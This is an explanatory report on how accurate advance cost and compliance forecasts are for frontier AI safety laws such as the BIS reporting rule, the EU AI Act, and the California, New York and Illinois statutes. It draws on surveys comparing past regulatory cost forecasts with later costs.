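# How accurate are advance cost and uptake forecasts for new AI safety rules?

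## What a cost or uptake forecast for an AI rule has to predict

Before a new regulation takes effect, someone usually estimates whom it will cover, what compliance will cost them and how many will comply. Economists call this an ex ante estimate. An ex post estimate covers the same effects after the regulation has applied for a while, but it still requires a guess at what would have happened without it. Governments present their ex ante estimates in an impact assessment, the official document on a proposed rule's expected costs and benefits. Rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are so new that almost all estimates for them are ex ante.

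The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, published one such figure in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would cover any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations of computation, or planning to within six months, as well as owners of very large computing clusters. They would have to notify BIS every quarter and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents and thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

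The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, divided 5,000 hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. CCIA (2024) objected that this "vastly underestimates" the work but offered no figure of its own. The 333 hours also depend on using 15 companies, the top of the BIS range. With five companies, the same total would allow 1,000 hours each, so the disagreement over effort per company is partly about the number of companies.

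### The formula and its terms

Underneath the BIS estimate is a formula that applies to any forecast of this kind:

**total incremental cost = number covered × unit cost × share complying**

The number covered is a count of companies, models, systems or reports. A covered developer is a company to which a given AI rule applies. Unit cost is the cost per item counted, so a cost per model must be multiplied by the number of models. Multiplying it by the number of companies gives the wrong total if any company releases more than one model in a year. The share complying, or uptake, is the fraction of those covered who do what the rule requires. For a voluntary code, it is the fraction of those invited. BIS in effect used 15 × 333 hours × 100 percent, since it made no allowance for companies that would ignore the notice.

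"Incremental" means that the forecaster subtracts the baseline, which is what companies would have done without the rule. If a developer spends $3 million a year on a safety framework and would have spent $2.5 million anyway, the incremental cost is $500,000 a year. BIS made a rough subtraction of this sort. Companies that had fully answered its January 2024 survey of developers would need to report only what had changed since.

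For frontier AI, a forecast may depend mostly on the baseline, meaning what companies would do without the rule. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the text of amendments to that state's frontier AI law, includes a legislative finding that the major developers already write and publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of California's bill, quotes supporters who called the new requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If they are right, requiring those companies to publish a framework adds little cost, though probably not zero, because a company that faces penalties for departing from its own framework has reason to pay lawyers to review it before publication.

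Nobody can observe a baseline, however. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) points out that an ex ante estimate has to model two worlds, one with the rule and one without it. An ex post estimate can use observations of the first, but the second remains hypothetical, so the baseline is still "in some degree arbitrary". The choice of baseline affects the estimated benefit as well as the cost. A forecaster who assumes that voluntary publication would have continued for years will estimate a low cost and little additional publication from the rule. Assuming that voluntary publication would have lapsed raises both estimates.

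Uptake needs its own forecast, even where money is not the concern. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's law aims to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. If developers filed late, with little detail or not at all, such a law would fail, though it could come in far under its cost forecast. When a rule costs less than forecast because few complied, Harrington and his co-authors count its cost as overestimated, and they add that its benefits were overestimated too.

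### How errors cancel

A forecast of total cost can be right even when its parts are wrong. Harrington and colleagues show this with a hypothetical pollution rule that requires plants to cut their emissions to 25 units a day each. The forecaster expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, but 200 plants spend $100,000 each, so the total is $20 million either way. The forecaster also assumes that each plant emitted 100 units a day before the rule, when the actual figure was 50. All the plants meet the limit.

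| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Emissions cut, units per day | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Cost per unit cut | about $2,667 | $4,000 |

The forecaster overestimated the cost per plant and underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed, but anyone who looks only at the $20 million will call the forecast perfect.

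An example with invented numbers shows how the same problem could arise with AI developers instead of plants. An agency forecasts that ten covered developers will spend $2 million each on a reporting duty. Twenty turn out to be covered, many of them smaller companies with one qualifying model, and they spend an average of $1 million. The total is $20 million, as forecast. But the regulator has twice as many files to read as it hired staff for, and a neighbouring state that uses the $2 million unit cost for its own bill starts with a figure twice the actual average.

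Uptake can hide an error in the same way. If 20 developers are covered and complying costs each one $2 million, as forecast, but only half comply, total spending is again $20 million. The total doesn't show that ten developers ignored the law. A forecast that states only a total is therefore hard to learn from afterwards, whether or not it proves accurate.

### Which costs go into the unit cost

Two careful estimators can disagree about unit cost because they include different expenses. Harrington and colleagues adapted an earlier list of the costs of environmental regulation and marked which ones US regulators' assessments normally include. The assessments always include capital, operating and maintenance costs. They sometimes include legal and other transaction costs, waiting time, plant closures and unemployment, and rarely include the government's own spending on monitoring and enforcement.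 They leave out diverted management attention, disrupted production, discouraged investment and slower innovation, as well as a possible gain, the stimulus a rule may give to cleaner technology.

Forecasts usually omit a cost because nobody has credible data on it, so the omitted costs may still be large. For a frontier developer, the counted costs would include staff hours, outside evaluators and computing time for tests. The omitted ones would include senior researchers' attention and, above all, a delayed release, which is an AI company's closest equivalent to disrupted production. Delaying a flagship model by a month could plausibly cost more than producing every document the rule requires. The BIS estimate was in hours of respondents' time and had no line for such costs.

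Counting the omitted items could raise or lower the estimated cost. Economy-wide models that Harrington and colleagues cite put the long-run social cost of regulation 30 to 50 percent above direct compliance spending. Studies of costs within firms vary much more. One, of the steel industry, found that total costs rose by up to 12 dollars for each dollar of reported pollution-control spending. Another, covering 11 industries, found a rise of only 80 cents, which would mean that compliance brought savings elsewhere in the plant. These findings vary too much to give forecasters a good basis for a standard mark-up. Forecasters can still check that the estimates they compare contain the same components, which Harrington and colleagues think matters far more than whether indirect costs are included.

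### The rules to be forecast

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission's guidelines identify as models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is the unit developers use to count training computation.) The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists what every such provider must produce: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them start in August 2026. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold,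 so the number of models it covers could change even if the industry does not. Providers may use a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, so a forecaster has to predict two uptake rates, one for the Act and one for the code.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. A large developer, meaning one that also has annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework and report on its assessments of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use of its models, by default every three months. All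 developers covered by the law have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature rewrote it to match California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original text defined large developers as those that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million in all. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law uses the $500 million revenue test instead. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent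 risk of death or serious injury. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York also charges large developers pro rata shares of the state's cost of running the law, under the provision in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. If that cost is fixed, each developer's share falls as the number of developers rises, and the total stays the same. A forecaster who estimates a typical fee and multiplies it by a revised number of developers will therefore get the wrong total. The fee also shifts the cost of government administration onto companies. Assessments rarely include that cost, but here a forecast needs to include it without counting it twice.

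On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same incident deadlines as New York's, 72 and 24 hours. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted materials. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements do not apply until the start of 2028.

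The baseline for a cost forecast has to account for the overlap among the three states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. A large developer that has kept a framework for California since 2026 will spend little more to satisfy Illinois in 2028, except on the audit, which neither of the other states requires. Estimating each law's cost as if no other AI law existed, then adding the estimates together, would count the same framework three times.

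### Who makes the forecasts, and what they stand to gain

An agency that wants its rule adopted benefits from a low cost estimate, which can also save it work. When Harrington and colleagues wrote, a US rule required a full impact assessment if its estimated annual costs exceeded $100 million. BIS prepared no separate analysis of effects on small business because it concluded that its respondents were all well-resourced technology companies. But an agency that expects a court challenge has reason to forecast higher costs, because an estimate based on the proven, expensive way of complying is easier to defend than a guess about cheaper methods. Agencies also have little incentive to check their forecasts afterward, since doing so uses staff time and may embarrass them.

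Legislatures ask a narrower question. They usually produce a fiscal note, which estimates what a bill will cost the government, as SB 53's does. For a bill on voluntary AI guidelines, the Congressional Budget Office expected the federal standards institute to need one extra person at $270,000 a year and found no private-sector mandate (CBO 2024). Companies that chose to follow the guidelines would still have spent money doing so. When a federal bill does impose a mandate, the office compares its cost with a threshold, which is $214 million in 2026. CBO (2026) said only that the cost of a sanctions bill's mandate would fall "well below" that threshold, which was enough for the purpose but is of very little use to a later forecaster. Sponsors benefit from low estimates, while a department that will have to enforce the law may prefer a high one because its estimate also serves as a budget request.

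Companies usually know most about their own costs and have the clearest motive to overstate them. CCIA used its objection to the 333 hours to argue for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and it later opposed SB 53. But Harrington and colleagues warn against assuming that companies always overstate costs. A company that expects a rule to hurt its rivals more than itself may prefer a low estimate. They give du Pont as a possible example, which held patents on substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments were phasing out. A large AI developer that already runs extensive safety tests could have a similar advantage over a smaller competitor. Companies can also overestimate costs in good faith, since they often find cheaper ways to comply only once they have to look for them.

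Think tanks and advocacy groups start from a position on the rule and work back to a forecast, and they stand to gain influence over whether the rule passes and in what form. Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that it would put no burden on smaller companies. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objected that compute is a poor measure of risk and that the reporting duty could fall disproportionately on open-source projects. Both claims depend first on who the rule covers. The strength of ITIF's objection depends on how many open-source projects would cross 10^26 operations, and BIS, which gave a range of zero to 15 companies, was not sure that anyone had crossed that threshold.

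## How past regulatory cost forecasts compared with later costs

CCIA, a technology trade association, thought that BIS had set its 5,000-hour estimate for AI reporting far too low. But most surveys of older forecasts found that regulators overestimated a rule's cost more often than they underestimated it. Whether readers should therefore discount official estimates by a standard percentage depends on how each survey chose its rules, what it counted as an error and how much a few extreme cases affect its results.

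### Twenty-five rules and a 25 percent yardstick

For their 1999 paper, Harrington and colleagues searched the literature, talked to more than 50 experts and found 25 rules that had both a regulator's cost forecast and a fairly detailed later estimate, usually by an academic or another independent analyst. Ten came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), eight from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and one each from Singapore, Norway and Ontario. In some cases, experts thought good evidence existed for a rule, but the researchers could not find it.

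The researchers called a forecast accurate if the later estimate fell within the forecaster's own range or, for a single-figure forecast, within 25 percent of that figure. This made it easier for forecasts with wide ranges to count as accurate. The underlying studies differed too much for the researchers to average the errors, so they sorted the rules into categories, separately for total cost, unit cost and the reduction in pollution or exposure achieved. Unit cost here usually means the cost per unit of pollution removed, rather than per company.

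| 25 rules | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Unit cost | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Reduction achieved | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The paper's abstract mistakenly gives six underestimates of total cost. Six is the number for unit cost, and the appendix, which lists every rule, shows two for total cost. Using the abstract's figure makes the ratio of overestimates to underestimates two to one instead of six to one. In the 2000 journal version, which covers 28 rules, Harrington and colleagues counted 14 overestimates and 3 underestimates of total cost.

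The two underestimates, for EPA's ban on the pesticide aldicarb and an OSHA rule on powered work platforms, did not involve much money. Overestimates were more common among the larger rules, so weighting the rules by cost would make the tendency to overestimate look stronger.

The appendix lists six of the 18 federal forecasts of unit cost as too high, six as too low and six as accurate, so EPA and OSHA did not tend to err in either direction. California and the foreign governments overestimated unit cost for six of their seven rules. EPA and OSHA still overestimated total cost for ten rules and underestimated it for only two, largely because they expected larger reductions than the rules achieved. They overestimated the reduction for nine of the 18 rules and underestimated it for one, the phase-out of leaded petrol.

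The appendix marks four of the 12 overestimates of total cost as cases where compliance differed substantially from what the forecaster had assumed, so these are not really costing errors. Plants spent far less than forecast on OSHA's coke-oven standard, in large part because they did not fully comply, although each unit of reduction cost more than forecast. EPA expected its 1986 ban on the pesticide dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then let farmers in several southern states use another pesticide, paraquat, which saved them about $400,000 a year. Without those four rules, overestimates of total cost still outnumber underestimates by eight to two.

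Some forecasts of total cost were accurate partly by luck. EPA overestimated the cost per ton in the first phase of its acid rain programme, which let power plants trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide. Its forecast of the total was about right because plants spent heavily on exhaust-cleaning equipment and cut emissions early to save permits for later. Ontario's forecast for its water rules was right in total across nine industries, but its forecasts for individual industries were not consistently accurate.

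Forecasts of total cost seem to have improved after 1981, when the White House began to oversee agencies' rules more closely. All five earlier federal forecasts were too high. Of the 11 later ones that the researchers could judge, five were too high, two were too low and four were accurate.

### Later surveys

*Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a report by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), covers 47 federal rules from 1976 to 1995, 40 of which had comparable figures. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), Simpson, then an economist at EPA, summarised the report's counts along with those of several European studies.

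Two more surveys came out of Resources for the Future, the research institute where Harrington worked. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, brought together nine new case studies with 34 comparisons of forecast and outcome. Only 12 concern costs, and the rest benefits or effectiveness. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023), in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. Their earlier working paper, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), gives a verdict for each rule.

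| Survey (total cost unless noted) | Comparisons | Too high | Too low | About right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | 25 | 12 | 2 | 5 (6 undetermined) |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11, including undetermined |
| OMB | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British rules, 2006, in Simpson | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| EU directives, 2006, in Simpson | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Morgenstern, all cost measures | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
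| Fraas and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

These rows overlap. OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington's survey, and Harrington and Morgenstern also worked on the British study. The surveys also differ in how far their errors lean in one direction. If regulators were equally likely to err in either direction, a split at least as uneven as OMB's 16 to 12 would occur by chance more than half the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 2 about one time in 80. But OMB's sample has a weakness. Fraas and colleagues point out that one unpublished study supplied 13 of its 18 EPA rules and that only five of the 18 were large enough to count as economically significant.

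Nine of the ten overestimates in Morgenstern's ten-to-two tally come from two studies. One study covered efficiency standards for five kinds of household appliance and found that all five sold for less than the Department of Energy had forecast. Morgenstern notes that it did not directly control for technical advances the forecasters had not foreseen. It may also have missed costs that buyers bore later, such as mould damage, for which owners of front-loading washing machines won compensation. The other study compared loans for sewage treatment in four states and counted each state separately. It relied on loan requests, which Morgenstern concedes are an imperfect measure of cost because applicants may request loans strategically. Counting one verdict per study would change the tally to about three to two.

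A Dutch case suggests that regulators can forecast costs well. The Netherlands estimated the cost of its first national environmental plan in eight parts, which totaled slightly over €12 billion. According to Simpson, that total was only 13 percent too high, and the European researchers who reported the result credited good Dutch statistics. The estimates for the individual parts were less accurate. Measures against acidification cost less than half the forecast and climate measures cost 36 percent more than forecast, though five of the eight estimates were within 25 percent.

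Fraas and colleagues were the most careful about their sources and reached the weakest conclusion about direction, declining to say whether EPA's forecasts are generally too high or too low. They could judge total cost for only three rules. For unit cost, their working paper lists four rules as probably overestimated, two as probably underestimated and two as unclear, often on evidence from only some of the companies. Even a clear result can depend heavily on the baseline. Pulp and paper mills spent 55 percent less capital than forecast on a set of pollution rules, but other reasonable baselines put the shortfall anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. A 100 percent shortfall would mean the rules caused no extra capital spending. EPA (2014) similarly called the four case studies in its own review of past rules "insufficient to draw broad conclusions".

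Researchers attribute the errors to several causes. Regulators sometimes estimate the cost of one version of a rule but issue another, miscount the plants or products it covers, fail to anticipate cheaper methods that companies find later, or assume more compliance than they get. Harrington and colleagues studied too few rules to tell how much each cause contributed.

### Companies' own forecasts

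Some of the most striking overestimates cited against governments were made by companies. During debate over the acid rain programme, industry forecasts of the cost of removing a ton of sulfur dioxide ran as high as $1,500. By 1999, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Harrington and colleagues describe this as the most cited example of government overestimation. EPA's own forecast for the programme's first phase was much more accurate. Fraas and colleagues report that the agency forecast annual costs of $700 million to $1.5 billion, and that later estimates for 1995 and 1996 were $700 million to $900 million.

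The economist Hart Hodges published a similar mixed set of 12 cases in 1997. The forecast was too high in all 12, and more than double the later cost in 11. These figures look much worse than OMB's or Harrington's, but Simpson explains that Hodges concentrated on industry's estimates. Harrington and colleagues add that Hodges compared some forecasts with later forecasts rather than observed costs, and that he did not account for what companies would have done without the rules.

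When researchers compared agency and company forecasts for the same rules, both tended to be too high, and the companies' forecasts were further off. In 1980 the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett checked forecasts of capital spending under five EPA rules. According to Simpson, industry overestimated in four cases and EPA in three. EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. A 2002 study of 17 fuel and vehicle rules found that EPA usually overestimated the resulting price increases but was more accurate than the manufacturers. The Stockholm Environment Institute found that companies' cost estimates in negotiations over European rules were consistently too high.

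An agency's cost forecast is not independent of industry's, because companies supply much of the data it uses. Companies can overestimate costs in good faith, for example when an analyst quotes the price of equipment already on the market.

Governments are much worse at forecasting their own spending, which they usually underestimate. Harrington and colleagues cite rail projects in eight US cities, where officials underestimated construction and running costs and overestimated the number of passengers. They suggest the difference arises because a company facing a new rule will complain if the agency's estimate is too low, while a contractor and the department that hires it both want the project to go ahead. If that explanation is right, the record of overestimated compliance costs is no guide to what a state will spend on running an AI law, and forecasts of that spending will probably be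 too low.

### Why most forecasts can be too high without bias

Simpson accepts the counts but disputes what people infer from them. A forecast is statistically biased if it differs from the average outcome the forecaster should have expected. A forecast can match that average and still be too high most of the time if costs are skewed, with most outcomes somewhat below the average and a few far above it.

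He gives three reasons to expect skewed costs. One is that forecasters multiply uncertain numbers. Suppose unit cost and the number covered are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The total cost is very high only when both are high, which is rare. The average total is 0.25, but the median is about 0.187, and nearly 60 percent of outcomes are below the average. Forecasts for AI rules also have to account for the share of those covered who comply, and a third factor with the same spread would put about 66 percent of outcomes below the average.

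Simpson's second reason comes from a standard economic model of a plant that has to cut its emissions. Although he assumed symmetrical uncertainty about prices and technology, the modeled costs were skewed, with 59 percent of them below the average.

The third reason is that innovation may give companies a cheap way to comply with most rules but occasionally fail, leaving them with very high costs. EPA's renewable fuel standard, which required refiners to use more biofuel, could be an example. Morgenstern reports that the price of the credits refiners needed exceeded EPA's cost forecast by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013, partly because the advanced biofuel industry developed more slowly than the agency had assumed. Credit prices give an upper bound on the cost, and speculation may have pushed them up, but mean and median prices were also well above the forecast. If a survey happens to include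 no such failures, its forecasts will look too high even if forecasts are right on average across all rules.

Simpson has a separate objection to averaging ratios. Many studies divide the forecast by the later cost and report that the average ratio is well above 1. Suppose a rule will cost either 50 or 150, with equal chances. The right forecast is 100, and the average ratio of forecast to outcome is

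**½ × (100 ÷ 50) + ½ × (100 ÷ 150) = 1.33**

A perfect forecaster therefore appears to overestimate costs by a third. The cause is a piece of mathematics called Jensen's inequality, which applies here because the uncertain quantity is in the denominator. Low outcomes inflate the ratio more than high outcomes reduce it, and a cost close to zero makes it enormous. Dividing the outcome by the forecast removes the problem:

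**½ × (50 ÷ 100) + ½ × (150 ÷ 100) = 1**

### Testing the argument on 18 rules

Simpson tested for bias directly by collecting every case he could find with clear figures for both forecast and later total costs. He used only regulators' forecasts. Seven of the 28 rules in Harrington's journal article qualified, and only one of those was EPA's. He added three British rules and the eight parts of the Dutch plan, for a sample of 18.

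| Rule | Forecast, $ million | Later estimate, $ million | Later ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario water | 58 | 51 | 0.88 |
| OSHA vinyl chloride | 1,000 | 253 | 0.25 |
| OSHA cotton dust | 280 | 83 | 0.30 |
| OSHA lead | 224 | 20 | 0.09 |
| OSHA formaldehyde | 11 | 6 | 0.55 |
| OSHA ethylene oxide | 24 | 25 | 1.04 |
| EPA acid rain, first phase | 764 | 779 | 1.02 |
| UK major accident hazards | 155 | 416 | 2.68 |
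| UK food hygiene | 5 | 25 | 5.00 |
| England farm animal welfare | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Dutch acidification | 2,620 | 1,248 | 0.48 |
| Dutch climate change | 617 | 839 | 1.36 |
| Dutch eutrophication | 1,471 | 814 | 0.55 |
| Dutch hazardous substances | 3,465 | 2,738 | 0.79 |
| Dutch waste management | 4,848 | 5,443 | 1.12 |
| Dutch soil clean-up | 914 | 881 | 0.96 |
| Dutch disturbance | 923 | 763 | 0.83 |
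| Dutch other | 1,939 | 2,140 | 1.10 |

Average ratios for these figures point in opposite directions depending on how they are calculated. Dividing each forecast by its outcome gives an average of about 1.9, which would suggest that regulators forecast nearly twice the true cost. Dividing each outcome by its forecast gives an average of about 1.1, which would suggest that they slightly underestimated it. One small British food rule that cost five times its forecast raises the second average substantially, and without that rule it drops to about 0.9.

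Simpson avoided both averages by fitting a line that predicts the later estimate from the forecast. In billions of dollars, the result was

**later estimate = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast**

If forecasts were unbiased, the first number should be 0 and the second, the slope, should be 1. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each number, are 0.132 and 0.084. Both results are within one standard error of those values, and Simpson could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. He reached the same conclusion after adjusting for the likelihood that expensive rules have larger errors.

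With so few rules, the test could easily miss a real bias. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope is about 0.77 to 1.13, so the data are also compatible with costs that rise by only 80 cents for each forecast dollar. In the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warns that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited, noisy data is not a strong argument for accepting it.

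The result also depends heavily on a few rules. The eight Dutch entries come from a single plan and make up 87 percent of the money in the sample. Fitting the line to the other ten rules gives a slope of about 0.48 with a standard error of 0.19, which would count as evidence of overestimation. Most of that evidence comes from OSHA's vinyl chloride rule, and removing it as well brings the slope back to about 0.94. Simpson calls the 18 cases a convenience sample, and removing one rule can change the conclusion, so the sample cannot settle whether regulators in general are biased.

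His skewness argument can also be tested against the older counts. In his example with two uncertain factors, a perfect forecaster would overestimate costs by more than 25 percent about three times for every two underestimates of that size. OMB's count of 16 overestimates to 12 underestimates is consistent with that ratio. Harrington's 12 to 2 is harder to explain by skewness, because 14 independent rules with that amount of skew would produce such a lopsided split less than one time in 20. Either costs are more skewed than in the example, or some of the forecasts were biased upward, or the researchers happened to collect rules whose costs had been overestimated.

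### Which rules researchers check

The last possibility is serious because none of these surveys used a random sample. Researchers study rules for which they can get data. Eleven of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed concern the acid rain programme, since power plants report their operations in unusual detail. Rules that use permits or charges are also easier to check because they leave a record of prices. Such rules were a tiny fraction of regulation but made up eight of the 25 in the 1999 survey, and regulators overestimated costs for seven of the eight. Harrington and colleagues admit that they may have picked rules especially prone to overestimation, and that economists have a stake in how market-based rules perform.

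In so small a sample, the choice of which rules and forecasts to include can affect the result. A reviewer told the same researchers about a rule requiring an extra brake light on cars, which cost about double its forecast. They left it out because they were studying environmental and workplace rules. For the phase-out of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, they could use a 1986 forecast that was too high or a revised 1988 forecast that was about right. They used the 1986 forecast because it had more influence on the US decision to sign the international treaty, so they counted the rule as an overestimate.

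Resources for the Future later tried to avoid such choices by checking whole classes of rules, such as every toxic air pollution standard issued under one section of the Clean Air Act. It could not get the data, so it held competitions for case studies and, as Morgenstern explains, chose the winners partly for their originality. Simpson suspects that his own sample has the opposite flaw, because rules with clear figures before and after may be the ones that somebody analysed carefully. That would make forecasts in general look more accurate than they are.

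Nobody can check the cost forecast for a rule that was never issued, a point Simpson takes from OMB. This probably hides some overestimates, because an agency that wrongly forecasts a very high cost may drop the rule. A forecast that is too low makes a rule more likely to be issued, and the error can then be seen in the actual cost. Consultation has the opposite effect, because companies protest when a forecast is too low and the agency corrects it, but few people have a reason to protest when it is too high. Harrington and colleagues think OSHA would probably have caught the error in its formaldehyde forecast if it had understated the cost. The surveys do not show which effect is stronger.

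### Whether to discount official estimates

The record does not support cutting every forecast by the same percentage. Of the forecasts for Simpson's 18 rules, nine were accurate by the 25 percent yardstick, six were too high and three were too low. Together the forecasts exceeded the later estimates by 17 percent, so cutting each one by about 14 percent would correct the total, but it would also reduce the number of accurate forecasts from nine to seven. A 25 percent cut would leave only three. The inaccurate forecasts missed by far more than any reasonable cut could correct, and some were already too low. According to Simpson, the ratio of forecast to later cost ranged from 0.207 to 11.2, and he considers this inaccuracy a bigger problem than any bias.

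A forecaster can still have good reason to lower a particular estimate, such as knowing that it was meant as a maximum. EPA's office for industrial water pollution deliberately estimated the upper bound of costs, and Harrington and colleagues recommend that agencies publish a best estimate alongside any maximum. The right figure also depends on its use. If costs are skewed, a legislator who wants a rule's most likely cost should get a lower number than a budget office that needs the average over many rules, and neither number is biased.

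Reducing only the total cost forecast would also leave the expected benefits too high if a rule cost little because companies ignored it, and it would not account for omitted costs. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) describes OMB's estimate of the yearly cost of major federal rules, $34 billion to $39 billion, as generally acknowledged to be too low because it omits so much.

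This evidence is also hard to apply to AI rules because most of it concerns pollution, workplace hazards, vehicles and energy. Many of the large overestimates involved equipment or chemicals for which companies later found cheaper substitutes. The staff hours needed to write a safety framework or answer a regulator's questions may not fall in the same way. A developer's own forecast is more suspect than an agency's, since companies overestimated by more wherever researchers compared the two. But the evidence doesn't justify lowering BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours to 4,000, and it is equally consistent with a true figure several times higher.

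## Settling which version of the rule is being costed

A cost forecast applies to one version of a rule, and lawmakers often change the rule before it takes effect. They may drop a duty, give it to another agency, exempt some companies or postpone the start date. Unless someone revises the forecast, people will later compare the final rule's actual cost with an estimate for an earlier version. The difference will look like a mistake about prices or technology, even if the forecaster costed the earlier version correctly.

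US agencies normally publish a proposed rule and take comments before they issue the final one. Harrington and colleagues describe a common belief in Washington that agencies propose strict rules expecting to soften them later. Agency staff often defend the tactic as a way to make a reluctant industry reveal its costs. In 1997 Morgenstern and Landy examined how twelve rules developed and found cost-saving changes in all twelve. Such changes often exempt part of an industry, allow more time or reduce record-keeping.

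Harrington and colleagues believe agencies' final estimates missed many of these changes, because some came only days before publication, often without input from the agency's economists. They knew of no formal study and relied on anecdotal evidence, which they called "fairly strong". Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post in EPA's policy office at the time, so the view was informed, but nobody had measured how often the error occurred or how large it was.

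Even when an agency revises its cost estimate, the new figure may not reflect how the rule changed. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of EPA's water pollution limits for industry between 1972 and 1978. EPA loosened the limits before proposing them and again before making them final, which should have lowered costs, yet its cost estimates went up both times. The increases may have come from new industry data, since the affected companies sent in most of the comments and virtually all of those about predicted costs.

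Uncertainty about a rule's text can also make a forecast too low. For three of the five hazardous waste rules that the economists Fraas and Lutter examined, EPA left out the cost of handling items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, partly because it was unsure whether the rules covered them. The rules did cover them, and EPA later exempted these items, saving an estimated $200 million. Fraas and Lutter took that figure to be the cost missing from the original forecasts.

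### California's late amendment

California legislators amended SB 53 on September 5, 2025, a week before the Assembly passed it. Under the amended bill, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the earlier version they reported to the Attorney General, who heads the state Department of Justice.

The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the amended bill describes the new arrangement but repeats a cost estimate that fits the old arrangement. The estimate for the Department of Justice is $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Their tasks include setting up reporting mechanisms and reviewing incident reports. The analysis gives no figure for the Office of Emergency Services.

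The missing cost appeared in the governor's budget proposal for 2026-27. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the Office needed two positions and $618,000 a year. The money would pay for a system to receive incident reports and another for developers' confidential summaries of catastrophic risk. The administration told committee staff that the earlier analysis had omitted the Office's costs because of late amendments.

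The Department of Justice lost this work but did not reduce its request. The budget proposal still gave it eight positions, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year afterward. Together the two agencies would receive about $2.8 million in 2026-27, 41 percent more than the $2 million in the floor analysis. The Office accounts for about three quarters of the difference. The department may need all eight people for enforcement alone, or it may have carried over its old estimate. The agenda has no breakdown by task to show which explanation is right. These were proposed amounts, and committee staff recommended leaving both items open for a later decision.

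In this case a late amendment made the forecast too low, whereas Harrington and colleagues expected late changes to leave forecasts too high. When a legislature moves a duty from one agency to another, it may pay for that duty twice, at least for a time.

The floor analysis does not estimate what developers would spend. It reprints a statement from the bill's author that describes companies above the compute threshold writing and publishing safety protocols, but the amended bill requires this only of those that also pass the revenue test. The others publish a shorter transparency report. An estimate that relied on the statement and multiplied the cost of a safety framework by the number of companies above the compute threshold could therefore count too many companies.

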